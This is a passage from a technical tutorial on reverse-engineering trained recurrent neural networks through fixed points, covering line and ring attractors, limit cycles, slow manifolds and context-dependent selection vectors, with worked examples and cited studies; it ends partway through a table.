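The missing points, which have two or more unstable directions, probably matter little for single-bit switches. Such a point has at most N − 2 stable directions, so the states that flow into it can't form a surface dividing one memory from another. A dividing surface requires a saddle with exactly one unstable direction, and the search found one in the transition that Sussillo and Barak tested. The missing points would matter more if two pulses arrived together, since the state would then have to cross a face of the cube instead of following an edge.

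It would be more serious if some of the missing points were attractors. An attractor has zero unstable directions, which is an even number, so the rule doesn't distinguish it from a face centre. The network's good performance suggests it doesn't settle into a wrong state during the task, but an unusual input might still send it to one. Running the network from a wide range of starting states would be a sensible test.

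Seven is also only a minimum. Any number of even and odd points could be missing in equal numbers without changing the count, which means that even a list that passes the test may be incomplete. In large random networks a complete list may not be feasible. For the same kind of tanh network, with random connections of variance g²/N, Sherf and colleagues give the growth rate of the number of fixed points with network size. If the connections in the two directions between a pair of units are independent and g is slightly above 1, the expected number grows roughly as

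$$e^{cN}, \qquad c = \frac{1}{2g^2} - \frac12 + \ln g.$$

At g = 1.1 and N = 1,000, this comes to about 5,000 fixed points. *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks* (2012) concludes that most of these points are saddles. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) describes searching a single random network repeatedly from random starting states until almost no new points turned up, and uses 40,000 of the points to test a theory of where they lie. By comparison, 600 searches can find at most 600 points.

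Most of those points may have little to do with what the network does. Sherf and colleagues note that the fixed points and the typical activity of a random network lie at different distances from the origin, and that the difference grows as g increases. Fixed points found by searching from states the network visits can support a claim about one transition, but they can't establish that the network has, say, exactly 26 fixed points.

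### The sine-wave generator

The flip-flop network rests at its attractors, whereas Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave generator circles around its fixed points at a distance. The generator has 200 units and 51 target frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per unit of time, which correspond to periods from about 63 down to 10.5 units of time.

At the fixed point inside each loop, the Jacobian has one unstable pair of complex eigenvalues and 198 stable directions, so a state near the point spirals outward in a plane while displacements in other directions decay. In the linear system the spiral would grow forever, but in the network the units saturate, which stops the growth, and the state settles on a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby states approach.

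The linear system can explain why the network oscillates and at roughly what frequency, but not how large the oscillation becomes. The frequency of the unstable pair of eigenvalues closely matches the target frequency for 51 different inputs with the same weights, which is strong evidence that the local dynamics set the frequency in this network.

For each of the four slowest oscillations, the search found two fixed points, one inside the loop and one outside. Sussillo and Barak analysed only the inner one, because it behaved like the fixed points for the other oscillations. The symmetry check doesn't apply to this network because it has bias terms, but the counting rule does because its rates are bounded. The inner point has two unstable directions, so it gives the required total of 1 by itself. The search must therefore have missed at least one other fixed point that cancels the outer point's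 contribution. If the outer point or a missed one is an attractor, a large enough disturbance could stop the slow oscillation.

### When the frequencies disagree

The frequency at the central point doesn't have to match the frequency on the cycle. Consider a system in polar coordinates, where r is the distance from the centre and θ the angle:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \mu r - r^3, \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1 + r^2.$$

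For positive μ, the fixed point at the centre has eigenvalues μ ± i, so its linearisation predicts a frequency of 1. The state spirals out to a cycle at r = √μ, where the actual frequency is 1 + μ. This is only 1 per cent above the prediction when μ = 0.01, but twice the prediction when μ = 1.

Comparing the linear and quadratic terms doesn't reveal the error in the predicted frequency, because the quadratic term is zero here and the neglected term is cubic. At μ = 0.38, the cubic term on the cycle is half the size of the linear term, and the true frequency is already 38 per cent above the prediction. Sussillo and Barak found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic term, but that would not have guaranteed the right frequencies. Their direct comparison with the targets is much better evidence.

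Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the task with several types of network. Each network again had one fixed point per input, with a single, mildly unstable oscillating mode. The mode's frequency was usually close to the target, but with small mismatches that varied systematically with the type of network and its activation function. They attribute these mismatches to the terms that a linear approximation leaves out.

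### Switching between rhythms

In the sine-wave generator, the constant input sets the frequency throughout. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to maintain a rhythm without such an input. A 100-millisecond pulse selects one of four frequency bands, and the network must then sustain the rhythm for several seconds with zero input. All four rhythms therefore belong to one system with the same weights and the same input.

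They trained 20 networks of 100 tanh units each, and training also set each unit's time constant. For the fixed-point analysis, they chose one network whose two fastest rhythms, beta (14–29 Hz) and gamma (30–50 Hz), used largely the same units, so a change in which units were active couldn't easily explain the switch between them. Searches starting near the average state of each rhythm found one unstable fixed point per rhythm.

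| | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the unstable mode | 27.7 Hz | 34.4 Hz |
| Growth per 1-millisecond step | 1.008 | 1.011 |
| Peak frequency when the network runs freely | 26.6 Hz | 32.0 Hz |

The predictions are 4 and 7.5 per cent too high. These differences are real, because the free runs lasted 5 seconds, long enough to distinguish frequencies 0.2 Hz apart. They are small enough that each point still predicts the correct band.

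The two points differ because the units have different average activity, and therefore different slopes. The average slope was 0.79 in the beta rhythm and 0.86 in the gamma rhythm. When Yamaguti and Nakamura kept the weights fixed and gradually moved the slopes from their beta values to their gamma values, the frequency of the leading unstable mode rose smoothly from the beta band into the gamma band. They used the average states rather than the exact fixed points, but the calculation still shows that changing the slopes is enough to change the rhythm of the linearised network.

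The counting rule gives a reason to search for more fixed points. If the reported complex pair is the only instability at each of these two points, each has two unstable directions and counts as +1, which gives a total of 2. The total has to be 1, so the network must have at least one other fixed point, with an odd number of unstable directions. That point might lie on the boundary between the rhythms.

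The other rhythms often switched differently. When the network went from alpha (8–13 Hz) to beta, the alpha oscillation disappeared from the output, which is the average over all units. But in 13 of the 20 networks, the individual units kept oscillating in the alpha band, with phases that cancelled out in the average. In one network, the units' alpha oscillations nearly doubled on average. An unstable mode can therefore be strong in the network's state without appearing in the output.

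Yamaguti and Nakamura applied the beta–gamma fixed-point analysis to only one network, and networks from different training runs switched between the same pair of rhythms in different ways. The result shows that training can produce this mechanism, but not how often it does.

### Memories stored as cycles

Pals, Macke and Barak (2024), in *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles*, studied a task in which the input oscillates, so it cannot be held constant during a search for fixed points. The network receives a steady reference oscillation and a brief stimulus, a or b. It then has to produce an oscillation that is nearly in phase with the reference if the stimulus was a, and half a cycle away from that phase if the stimulus was b.

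Their solution was to look at the state only once per reference cycle, always at the same phase. The rule that takes the state from one look to the next is called a Poincaré map:

$$\kappa_{c+1} = P(\kappa_c),$$

where κ holds the two coordinates that describe the network's activity and c counts the cycles. (The connection matrix has rank two, which is why two coordinates are enough for all 512 units.) If a state returns to exactly the same place after one cycle, it is a fixed point of P and lies on a closed loop in the original network. The eigenvalues of P's Jacobian at that point are known as Floquet multipliers. They follow the discrete-time rule, so the loop is stable if all of them have magnitude below 1.

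Pals and colleagues found two stable loops, one for each memory. They needed the stability analysis to show that the loops were stable, because a trial lasts only 0.8 seconds, about six reference cycles, and a slowly fading oscillation could have looked much the same over that time.

They then applied each stimulus as a constant input and gradually increased its strength. Above a critical strength, one of the loops merged with an unstable loop and vanished, leaving only the loop for the correct memory. When the stimulus ends, both loops are stable again, but the state is already on its way to the correct one. The self-exciting unit switches in the same way when a pulse above 0.533 removes one of its attractors.

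Some networks trained on this task learned a different solution, in which the units distinguish a from b by their average activity rather than their phase. Pals and colleagues compare it to memories stored at fixed points. The solution a network learned depended on its initial weights and the training set-up, so an analyst can't infer from the task alone which kind of object to look for.

If the input is constant, a limit cycle always has one multiplier equal to 1, because a state pushed forward along the loop stays ahead. In the polar system above, the other multiplier, for changes in radius, is about 0.32 at μ = 0.1, so such a change shrinks to about a third of its size in one turn.

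A network can use this persistent phase to count. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) describes trained networks that use it to add up the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Each number arrives as a pulse that shifts the phase by nearly the same amount wherever the state is on the loop. The shifts add up over the trial, and the final phase gives the answer. The loop is well suited to modular arithmetic because a full turn returns the phase to its starting value.

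Basin boundaries can contain cycles too. Dabholkar and Barak constructed a system with stable cycles at radii 1 and 3, separated by an unstable cycle at radius 2. This unstable cycle is the basin boundary and contains no fixed points, so a search on q cannot find it. By the counting rule, a network with continuous, bounded rates always has a fixed point, but that point need not be near the boundary.

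Networks can learn cycles even when the task is not periodic. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) reports that networks trained on delayed-response tasks bridged the delay with either a limit cycle or a continuous set of slow points. Which one emerged depended on the task's structure and the learning rate.

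## Lines and planes of slow points

A network with eight attractors can remember one of eight things. Some tasks instead require it to hold a quantity, such as an angle or a running total, which takes a continuous range of fixed points. If these points form a curve that attracts nearby states, the curve is a line attractor, and the position along it represents the stored number. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) explains that, unlike an ordinary attractor, a line attractor corrects only the part of a small push that moves the state off the curve, so any displacement along the curve remains.

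### A line in two units

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other. With inputs x₁ and x₂ added, the equations are

$$\frac{dh_1}{dt} = -h_1+\max(0,\,1-h_2+x_1), \qquad \frac{dh_2}{dt} = -h_2+\max(0,\,1-h_1+x_2).$$

Without input, every state with h₁ + h₂ = 1 and both activities between 0 and 1 is a fixed point. The Jacobian along this line is

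$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 0 along the line, in the direction (1, −1), and −2 across it, in the direction (1, 1).

Subtracting the two equations shows how the network stores a number. While both units are active,

$$\frac{d(h_1-h_2)}{dt} = x_1-x_2,$$

so the difference between the activities adds up the difference between the inputs, and stops changing when the inputs stop. If unit 1 receives a pulse of height 0.2 for one unit of time, the state moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). A pulse of 0.1 into unit 2 then takes it to (0.55, 0.45). Equal pulses into both units leave no lasting trace. At the end of the line the store is full, and the network forgets any further push in the same direction.

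### Recognising a line attractor

In a large network, an analyst can identify a line attractor by four signs:

1. The slow points lie on a curve, close to states that the network visits during the task.
2. Each point has one marginal mode (an eigenvalue near 0 in continuous time or near 1 in discrete time), and all the other modes decay much faster.
3. The right eigenvector of the marginal mode is tangent to the curve.
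4. Inputs that should change the stored number push the state along the curve. Their projections onto the left eigenvector, ℓᵀJ^inp x, are large and have the correct sign, while the projections of irrelevant inputs are near zero.

These signs are not independent of each other. Let h(s) be the state at position s along a curve of exact fixed points. The velocity F(h(s)) is zero for every s, so its derivative along the curve is zero too:

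$$J\,\frac{dh}{ds} = 0.$$

The tangent to an exact curve of fixed points is therefore a right eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, also called a marginal mode. For slow points, the right-hand side is the rate at which the velocity changes along the curve, which should be small. If the eigenvector and the tangent point in different directions, the points may not be slow enough, or the curve may only reflect where the searches happened to stop.

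This argument does not restrict the input weights, so how the inputs move the state relative to the curve is separate evidence. Movement along the curve should also change the network's output through the output weights.

### The moving average

Sussillo and Barak's running-average network has to store two numbers. Its 100 units receive one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, and another input indicates when a pulse is present. After each pulse, the network must output the average of the last two values.

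The network has to remember the last pulse as well as this average. For example, the last two pulses could be 0.6 and then 0.2, or 0.8 and then 0. The average is 0.4 in both cases, but if the next pulse is −0.4, the correct output is −0.1 in the first case and −0.2 in the second.

Training produced a plane of slow points rather than the plane of fixed points that a designer might use to build such a memory. At each slow point, two modes had eigenvalues close to zero and the other 98 decayed quickly.

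Sussillo and Barak treat the two best minima they found as fixed points, and these organise the slow movement on the plane. One attracts the state along both directions in the plane, while the second attracts it along one direction and repels it along the other. To make this movement visible, they ran the network from slow points for 1,000 seconds. At the highest starting speed, the state could move about 0.45 in that time, but only 0.013 in the 30 seconds or so of a normal trial. The plane therefore can't hold a memory indefinitely, but it can hold one for as long as the task requires.

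These two points fail the counting rule from the previous section. The attractor counts as +1 and the saddle as −1, so they sum to 0 instead of 1. Either the search missed another fixed point, or the saddle is really a ghost.

Sussillo and Barak also tested how robust the plane was by adding random noise to the recurrent weights, with standard deviations η from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1. At each noise level, they made 50 damaged networks and tested each on 1,000 examples. In a network with η = 0.006, the plane was still in roughly the same place, but all its slow points had become faster and there was a fixed point away from the plane. The output drifted, but the mean squared error at this noise level averaged less than 0.01.

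The damage increased the typical error from 0.0003 to as much as 0.1. But the damaged networks could still do most of the task, since a network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of about 0.17.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

In 2019, when recurrent networks were still a standard choice for text, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types to classify sentiment. Three of them, the LSTM, the GRU and the UGRNN, have gates that control what the network keeps, while the fourth is a simple "vanilla" network without gates. Each type learned to classify Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews, and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

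"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" describes an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews in most detail. After training, two or three dimensions captured about 90 per cent of the variance in the network's activity, far fewer than before. When the network started from randomly chosen states that it had visited and received no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Its roughly 500 slow points formed a curve whose main direction matched the output weights.

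The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens (roughly, words), and the next two about 100. Over a typical review of 175 words, the slowest mode keeps

$$e^{-175/1000} \approx 84\%$$

of what enters it, and each of the next two keeps about 17%. A word near the start of a review can therefore still influence the verdict at the end through the slowest mode.

The network is only approximately one-dimensional, though. After 50 words, the two modes with time constants of 100 tokens still keep 61% of their input, so they could affect how the network treats recent words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the slowest mode and acknowledged that others probably contribute.

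To test how words move the state along the line, they averaged the input projection over 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. At fixed points all along the curve, positive and negative words had projections of opposite sign, and neutral words had projections near zero. The right eigenvector also lined up with the curve far better than random directions did. So words like "great" and "bad" move the state towards opposite ends of the line, and its position reflects the balance of positive and negative words so far.

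This amounts to adding up a score for each word, regardless of word order. If the networks did nothing more, a simple classifier based on word counts should perform about as well as they did.

| Test accuracy | Word counts | Vanilla | UGRNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 95.1% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 87.1% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 80.1% |

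A classifier using word counts did better than all four networks on IMDB and came close to them on the treebank. The gated networks had a clear advantage only on Yelp. That advantage was about two percentage points and might come from handling phrases such as "not bad".

The other combinations of network and dataset gave similar results to the LSTM on Yelp, except for the vanilla network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation. It was also the only network on that dataset that did worse than word counts. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues analysed only the best-performing networks, so their results don't show how often training produces a line attractor.

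### How many dimensions a task needs

With only two classes, a single number can record the balance of evidence. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) studied networks with more classes. They found that with three classes, the slow points formed a flat triangle with one corner for each class, whereas they had expected the network to keep three scores.

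Two dimensions are enough because only the differences between the scores matter. A text with 5, 3 and 1 words of evidence for the three classes should get the same answer as one with 7, 5 and 3. For the same reason, N separate classes need N − 1 dimensions. LSTMs trained on real text matched this count, with two slow modes for three classes and three for four.

Star ratings need fewer dimensions because the classes have an order. Networks that predicted one to five stars had two slow modes rather than four. Aitken and colleagues could predict such reductions from the training data alone. They made a table of how often each word appears in each class and counted how many independent patterns accounted for most of it.

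Training settings also affect the number of dimensions, which can fall with a stronger penalty on large weights and rise with a weaker one. An analyst should therefore count the slow modes in the network itself and use the task only as a guide.

In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (2024), Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel found a plane of fixed points in recurrent networks trained on many classification tasks at once. In each trial, the recurrent network received 20 noisy observations of a hidden point in a square, transformed by a separate, fixed nonlinear network. It then had to report which side of each of several lines the point was on. With 24 lines, the recurrent network's fixed points formed a two-dimensional sheet. Two modes at each fixed point had eigenvalues near zero, and the rest decayed much faster.

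The network therefore stored an estimate of the point's two coordinates rather than 24 separate answers. A linear readout of the coordinates, fitted on three quadrants of the square, also predicted them in the fourth (median r² = 0.96 across five networks).

The sheet did not form when Vafidis and colleagues trained a network without input noise. They attribute this to what the network has to output. With noisy observations, the best answer is a probability that depends on how far the point seems to be from the line, and the distances to two crossing lines are enough to locate a point in the plane. Without noise, the network only needs to determine which side of each line the point is on, and many different points give the same answers.

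They also prove that, with noise and enough different lines, the state of any optimal classifier must contain an estimate of the point. The proof does not require that state to stay constant after the input stops, so the evidence for a plane attractor comes from the trained networks.

### One ring for each context

A network can also have several continuous attractors and switch between them. Low, Giocomo and Williams (2023), in *Remapping in a recurrent neural network model of navigation and context inference*, trained 248-unit networks to estimate their position on a circular track from a velocity signal. The networks also had to store which of two contexts they were in, and brief pulses changed the context at random times. After 300 steps, the average error in position was 8.1 degrees, and the networks always output the right context.

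A network that encodes position on a circular track needs a ring of slow points rather than a line with ends. In one such network, Low and colleagues set the input to zero and found 988 approximate fixed points. About 60 per cent lay on two rings, one for each context, and most of these had a largest eigenvalue close to 1. Their leading eigenvectors pointed in directions that encode position. The remaining fixed points formed a ring of saddles between the other two rings, and their leading eigenvectors pointed from one context towards the other.

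This combines a ring attractor with the switching mechanism of the three-bit memory. The unstable modes at the saddles are nearly orthogonal to the directions that encode position, so the state can change context without losing the encoded position on the track.

The two rings were more closely aligned than the task required. Let x⁽¹⁾ and x⁽²⁾ be the average states at the same position in the two contexts, and let W be the output weights for position. The output must not depend on the context, so

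$$W x^{(1)} = W x^{(2)}.$$

This means only that W maps the difference between the two states to zero. W has two rows, so it maps 246 of the 248 dimensions to zero, and the difference could vary from position to position. In the trained networks it was roughly the same vector everywhere. Low and colleagues suggest that this is because the context input can produce such a shift in a single step, wherever the state is on the ring.

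The same arrangement appeared in larger versions of the task. With two position variables, each context had a torus (the surface of a doughnut) instead of a ring. With three contexts, the three rings were arranged like the corners of an equilateral triangle. The networks could learn up to ten contexts, with one ring for each. But Low and colleagues describe the fixed points of only one network in detail.

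### Why an exact line does not survive

The line in the two-unit network exists only because its weights have exactly the right values. The table shows what happens to the stored difference, h₁ − h₂, after changes of 1 per cent to the weights.

| Change | Fixed points afterwards | Effect on the stored difference in 10 units of time |
|---|---|---|
| Both inhibitory weights from −1 to −0.99 | one attractor in the middle | shrinks by about 10% |
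| Both inhibitory weights from −1 to −1.01 | an attractor at each end, a saddle in the middle | grows by about 10% |
| Constant drive to unit 2 from 1 to 1.01 | one attractor at one end | falls by 0.1, whatever its value |

In the last row, the zero eigenvalue is not evidence of memory, just as it is not at a ghost. Changing the constant drive leaves the Jacobian the same but removes the fixed points in the middle, so the stored number drifts at a steady rate.

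Almost any change to the equations breaks up an exact continuous attractor in this way. The weights of a trained network are never exact, and the connections in a brain constantly fluctuate, so neither seems likely to contain such an attractor. Other models are no more robust. When Ságodi and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a six-unit model of how flies track their heading, its ring of fixed points broke up into 2 to 12 separate points.

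Their reply to this objection relies on a theorem that Neil Fenichel proved in the 1970s. Write y for the position along the continuous attractor and z for the displacement to the side. After a change of size ε, the equations take the form

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \varepsilon\,g(y,z,\varepsilon), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = h(y,z,\varepsilon).$$

When ε = 0, states on the attractor do not move. If the attractor is bounded, includes any ends it has, and attracts from every side at rates that stay above some positive minimum, the theorem guarantees that a slow manifold remains after any small enough change. This manifold is a curve or surface close to the original attractor and with the same shape. It still attracts nearby states, although the individual fixed points may disappear. States on the manifold move at a speed proportional to ε and can leave it only at its ends.

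Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse: if the speed along a slow manifold is at most η, a change of size η or less can turn it into an exact continuous attractor. The maximum speed therefore measures how close a network is to the ideal. It also limits the memory error, since in time t

$$\text{average error} \le t \times \text{maximum speed}.$$

With inhibitory weights of −0.99, the maximum speed on the line is about 0.007, so the error after 10 units of time is at most about 0.07. The actual error averages about 0.034 over stored differences spread evenly from −1 to 1.

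The theorem does not give a threshold for how small the change must be. In practice, an analyst can check for a clear gap between the slow modes and the rest. In the sentiment LSTM, a gap of about tenfold separates one slow mode from the others, but two of the others still matter over a few dozen words.

Sussillo and Barak's noise experiment had shown a slow manifold surviving in this way eleven years earlier, without the theorem.

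### When the line is a chain of points

A search with a stricter cutoff may show that a supposed line is a chain of separate attractors with saddles between them. Ságodi and colleagues trained networks to remember an angle, with noise added to the state, using ten networks for each of five types and three sizes. All the solutions had a slow ring. Most rings were such chains, with alternating attractors and saddles, but a few networks stored the angle in slow cycles instead. They describe the detailed structure of only a representative set.

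Over the 256 steps of training, the memory error stayed within the limit set by the maximum speed, and networks with very different numbers of fixed points could perform equally well. On much longer runs, each state ended up at the nearest attractor, so networks with fewer attractors made larger errors.

As an example, take a ring on which the stored angle θ, in radians, drifts according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -0.0002\,\sin 8\theta.$$

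The network has eight attractors, 45 degrees apart, with saddles halfway between them. In 100 steps the angle moves by at most 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. After 10,000 steps almost every state has reached an attractor, and the error in the angle is up to 22.5 degrees and averages 11.25 degrees.

For a task that lasts 100 steps, the analyst can say that this network stores an angle to within about a degree. They can also call the ring an approximate continuous attractor if nearby states return to it much faster than they drift along it. But the network can't hold every angle indefinitely, because in the long run it retains only which of eight attractors the state reached. The number eight doesn't explain the network's performance on the task, since a ring with four or twelve attractors and the same maximum speed would have the same error limit.

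*Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* reports maximum speeds of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in networks trained to remember a direction, and concludes that the networks can hold arbitrary values without drifting towards separate attractors. But a speed of 10⁻³ allows a drift of up to 0.1 in 100 units of time, so the conclusion holds only for a limited period.

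Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that "line attractor" and "ring attractor" are the wrong names for what trained networks contain. They reanalysed a 256-unit network in which earlier work had reported a ring attractor for remembering an angle. They fitted a curved surface that follows the two unstable modes of an unstable fixed point outward. On this surface, the supposed ring consisted of two fixed points, one stable and one unstable, and two slow paths leading from the unstable point to the stable one.

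Such a loop survives small changes to the weights, because states return to it faster than they move along it. But since it has only one attractor, nearly every stored angle eventually drifts to the same place. An analyst who looked only at the fixed points would conclude that the network has no memory for angles. The network can do the task because the drift is slow, so the explanation must include the speed along the loop as well as the two fixed points.

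Marraffa and colleagues also object that cutoffs for slow points are subjective and that linear approximations are valid only around true fixed points. I think the second claim is too strong, because Sussillo and Barak's inequalities can hold around a slow point if the velocity there is small enough. But Marraffa and colleagues are right that no single linear approximation can describe a region with several isolated fixed points. Their curved surfaces can describe such a region, although the method needs at least one known fixed point to start from.

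A simulation can show how long a particular network behaves like a continuous store. The analyst starts the network from many stored values, runs it with the input held constant, and plots the value it holds later against the value it started with. While the memory is still continuous, the points lie close to the diagonal. If the line is a chain of separate attractors, the points gradually form a staircase with one step for each attractor. If the staircase appears only long after the task would have ended, the separate attractors have little effect on how the network performs the task.

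## How context selects which input is remembered

A line attractor adds up the input's projection onto its left eigenvector. But in many tasks the same input should count in some contexts but not others, so the network must be able to change what it adds up.

### Motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied monkeys that watched moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkey had to report either the direction in which most of the dots were moving or their most common colour. The dots were the same in both contexts, so the monkey had to accumulate noisy evidence about one feature and ignore the other.

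The activity recorded in the frontal cortex reflected both features in both contexts. This suggested that the relevant feature was selected within the circuit that accumulates the evidence, rather than by blocking the irrelevant feature before it reached the frontal cortex.

Mante and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same task and linearised them around slow points. With the context signal held constant, the slow points formed a line, and the state's position along it represented the evidence so far. Each context had its own line. Motion and colour both pushed the state in both contexts, but the selection vector (the left eigenvector of the slow mode) differed between contexts. So once the state had relaxed back to the line, only the relevant feature had changed its position along the line.

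Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose that near the line, unit 2 excites unit 1 in the motion context:

$$\frac{d\Delta h_1}{dt} = \Delta h_2, \qquad \frac{d\Delta h_2}{dt} = -\Delta h_2,$$

and inhibits it in the colour context:

$$\frac{d\Delta h_1}{dt} = -\Delta h_2, \qquad \frac{d\Delta h_2}{dt} = -\Delta h_2.$$

In both contexts, unit 2 decays and unit 1 keeps its value, so the line runs along (1, 0). The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. A pulse of motion evidence moves the state by (0.5, 0.5) and a pulse of colour evidence moves it by (0.5, −0.5). The table shows the position along the line after each pulse.

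| Pulse | Context | At once | After 1 time unit | After 5 time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | motion | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Motion | colour | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Colour | motion | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Colour | colour | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The last column matches the dot products of the selection vectors with the inputs. For motion, these are (1, 1)·(0.5, 0.5) = 1 and (1, −1)·(0.5, 0.5) = 0. Immediately after a pulse, the state is the same in both contexts. The states diverge only as unit 2 decays, adding its activity to unit 1 in one context and subtracting it in the other.

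Pulses for opposite answers have opposite signs, with right and red counted as positive. If a trial contains five pulses for rightward motion, two for leftward motion, one for red and six for green, the state ends at 3 in the motion context and at −5 in the colour context.

### An exact split

Context could also change the input itself, instead of the selection vector. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, separate the two contributions. Write i for the displacement that a pulse causes and s for the selection vector, with subscripts for the contexts in which the feature is relevant or irrelevant. A bar denotes the average over the two contexts and Δ the difference, relevant minus irrelevant. Then

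$$s_{\mathrm{rel}}\cdot i_{\mathrm{rel}} - s_{\mathrm{irr}}\cdot i_{\mathrm{irr}} = \bar s\cdot\Delta i + \Delta s\cdot\bar i.$$

To derive this, write each vector as its average plus or minus half of its difference:

$$\left(\bar s+\tfrac12\Delta s\right)\cdot\left(\bar i+\tfrac12\Delta i\right) - \left(\bar s-\tfrac12\Delta s\right)\cdot\left(\bar i-\tfrac12\Delta i\right).$$

When we multiply this out, the terms s̄·ī and ¼Δs·Δi appear in both products and cancel. This leaves exactly the right-hand side above, however large the changes are.

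Pagan and colleagues call s̄·Δi input modulation and Δs·ī selection-vector modulation. In the two-unit example, motion has Δi = 0, Δs = (0, 2) and ī = (0.5, 0.5), so the first term is zero and the total effect of 1 comes from selection-vector modulation.

Using averages is a sensible convention because it treats the two contexts alike. The sum s_rel·Δi + Δs·i_irr is also exact, but it can divide the total effect differently. For example, if s and i are single numbers that both rise from 1 in the irrelevant context to 2 in the relevant one, the total effect is 3. Using averages attributes 1.5 to each change, while the alternative attributes 2 to the change in input and 1 to the change in the selection vector.

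### Activations and firing rates

The split also depends on which variables describe the state. An analyst can linearise in terms of the units' activations h or their outputs r = tanh(h), which neuroscientists usually compare to firing rates. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the units' slopes at the fixed point. Small displacements then satisfy Δr = DΔh, and the two linear systems are

$$\frac{d\Delta h}{dt} = (-I+WD)\,\Delta h + b\,x, \qquad \frac{d\Delta r}{dt} = (-I+DW)\,\Delta r + Db\,x,$$

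where x is the evidence about one feature and b contains its input weights. The weights are the same in both contexts. In activations, the input vector is b, so Δi is zero and the whole context effect is selection-vector modulation. In firing rates, the input vector is Db. The context signal moves the fixed point and thereby changes the slopes, so part of the same effect can become input modulation.

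The total does not change. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks (RNNs) before vs after*, show that if s_r is a left eigenvector in firing rates, then s_h = Ds_r is the corresponding one in activations. Therefore

$$s_h\cdot b = s_r\cdot Db.$$

The shares can differ completely. In one example, two units excite themselves and each other, all with weight 1. In the motion context, a constant input of (−0.82, −0.05) holds their slopes at 0.75 and 0.25, and in the colour context the slopes are swapped. In both contexts the Jacobian has eigenvalues 0 and −1, so the linearised network can store a number. The input weights for motion are (1.5, −0.5).

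| | Motion context | Colour context |
|---|---|---|
| Activations: input vector | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Activations: selection vector | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Firing rates: input vector | (1.125, −0.125) | (0.375, −0.375) |
| Firing rates: selection vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Lasting effect of the pulse | 1 | 0 |

The network correctly ignores motion in the colour context. This is entirely selection-vector modulation when described in activations and entirely input modulation when described in firing rates, even though the network and its weights are the same.

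The shares differ because D differs between the contexts. Applying the same invertible matrix to the state in both contexts would leave both shares unchanged, because the resulting changes in the input and selection vectors would cancel.

The totals agree only if both descriptions use the same units for position on the line. If an analyst scales the direction of the line to length 1 in each description, the motion pulse in the example has an effect of 1.41 in activations and 0.79 in firing rates. Measuring the lasting change in the network's output avoids this problem.

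*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* explains that Mante and colleagues could not see input modulation in their networks because they linearised in activations. This is correct, but their analysis still captured the full effect of context. As the technical note points out, both linear systems describe the same trajectories, and the one in activations assigns the whole effect to the selection vector.

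But it does change how much we can learn from the 2013 result. When the state is expressed in activations, the input vector cannot change with context. Since the networks did the task and the linear approximation held, the selection vector had to change. The finding that the network used selection-vector modulation alone therefore followed from the choice of variables. The line of slow points in each context was a real discovery, because a network could have solved the task without one.

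*Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023), which cites the technical note, proves that linearising a network before or after dividing time into steps gives the same equations. This does not settle the matter, because its linearisation replaces the nonlinear function with the function's argument. That sets every slope to 1, so context cannot change the slopes.

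How much each feature eventually changes the output in each context, and how quickly, is the same in both descriptions. In both descriptions, if the weights are fixed, context works by moving the state to a region where the units have different slopes. If the units that receive the feature have the same slopes in both contexts, Db doesn't change, so the effect is due to the selection vector in both descriptions.

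Input modulation in firing rates does not by itself show that an earlier sensory area filtered the feature. Such filtering would change the input in activations as well as in firing rates, but in the two-unit network the modulation seen in firing rates comes from the slopes of the network's own units.

### Direct and indirect input modulation

Pagan and colleagues, working in firing rates, divide input modulation further by splitting Δi into two parts. The part parallel to the line attractor gives direct input modulation, and the part perpendicular to it gives indirect input modulation.

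The next table uses the dynamics of the first two-unit example, where the line runs along (1, 0). The selection vector stays at (1, 1) for both kinds of input modulation. The last three columns show how much further the pulse moves the state along the line when the feature is relevant than when it is not.

| Mechanism | Pulse when relevant | Pulse when irrelevant | At once | After 1 time unit | After 5 time units |
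|---|---|---|---|---|---|
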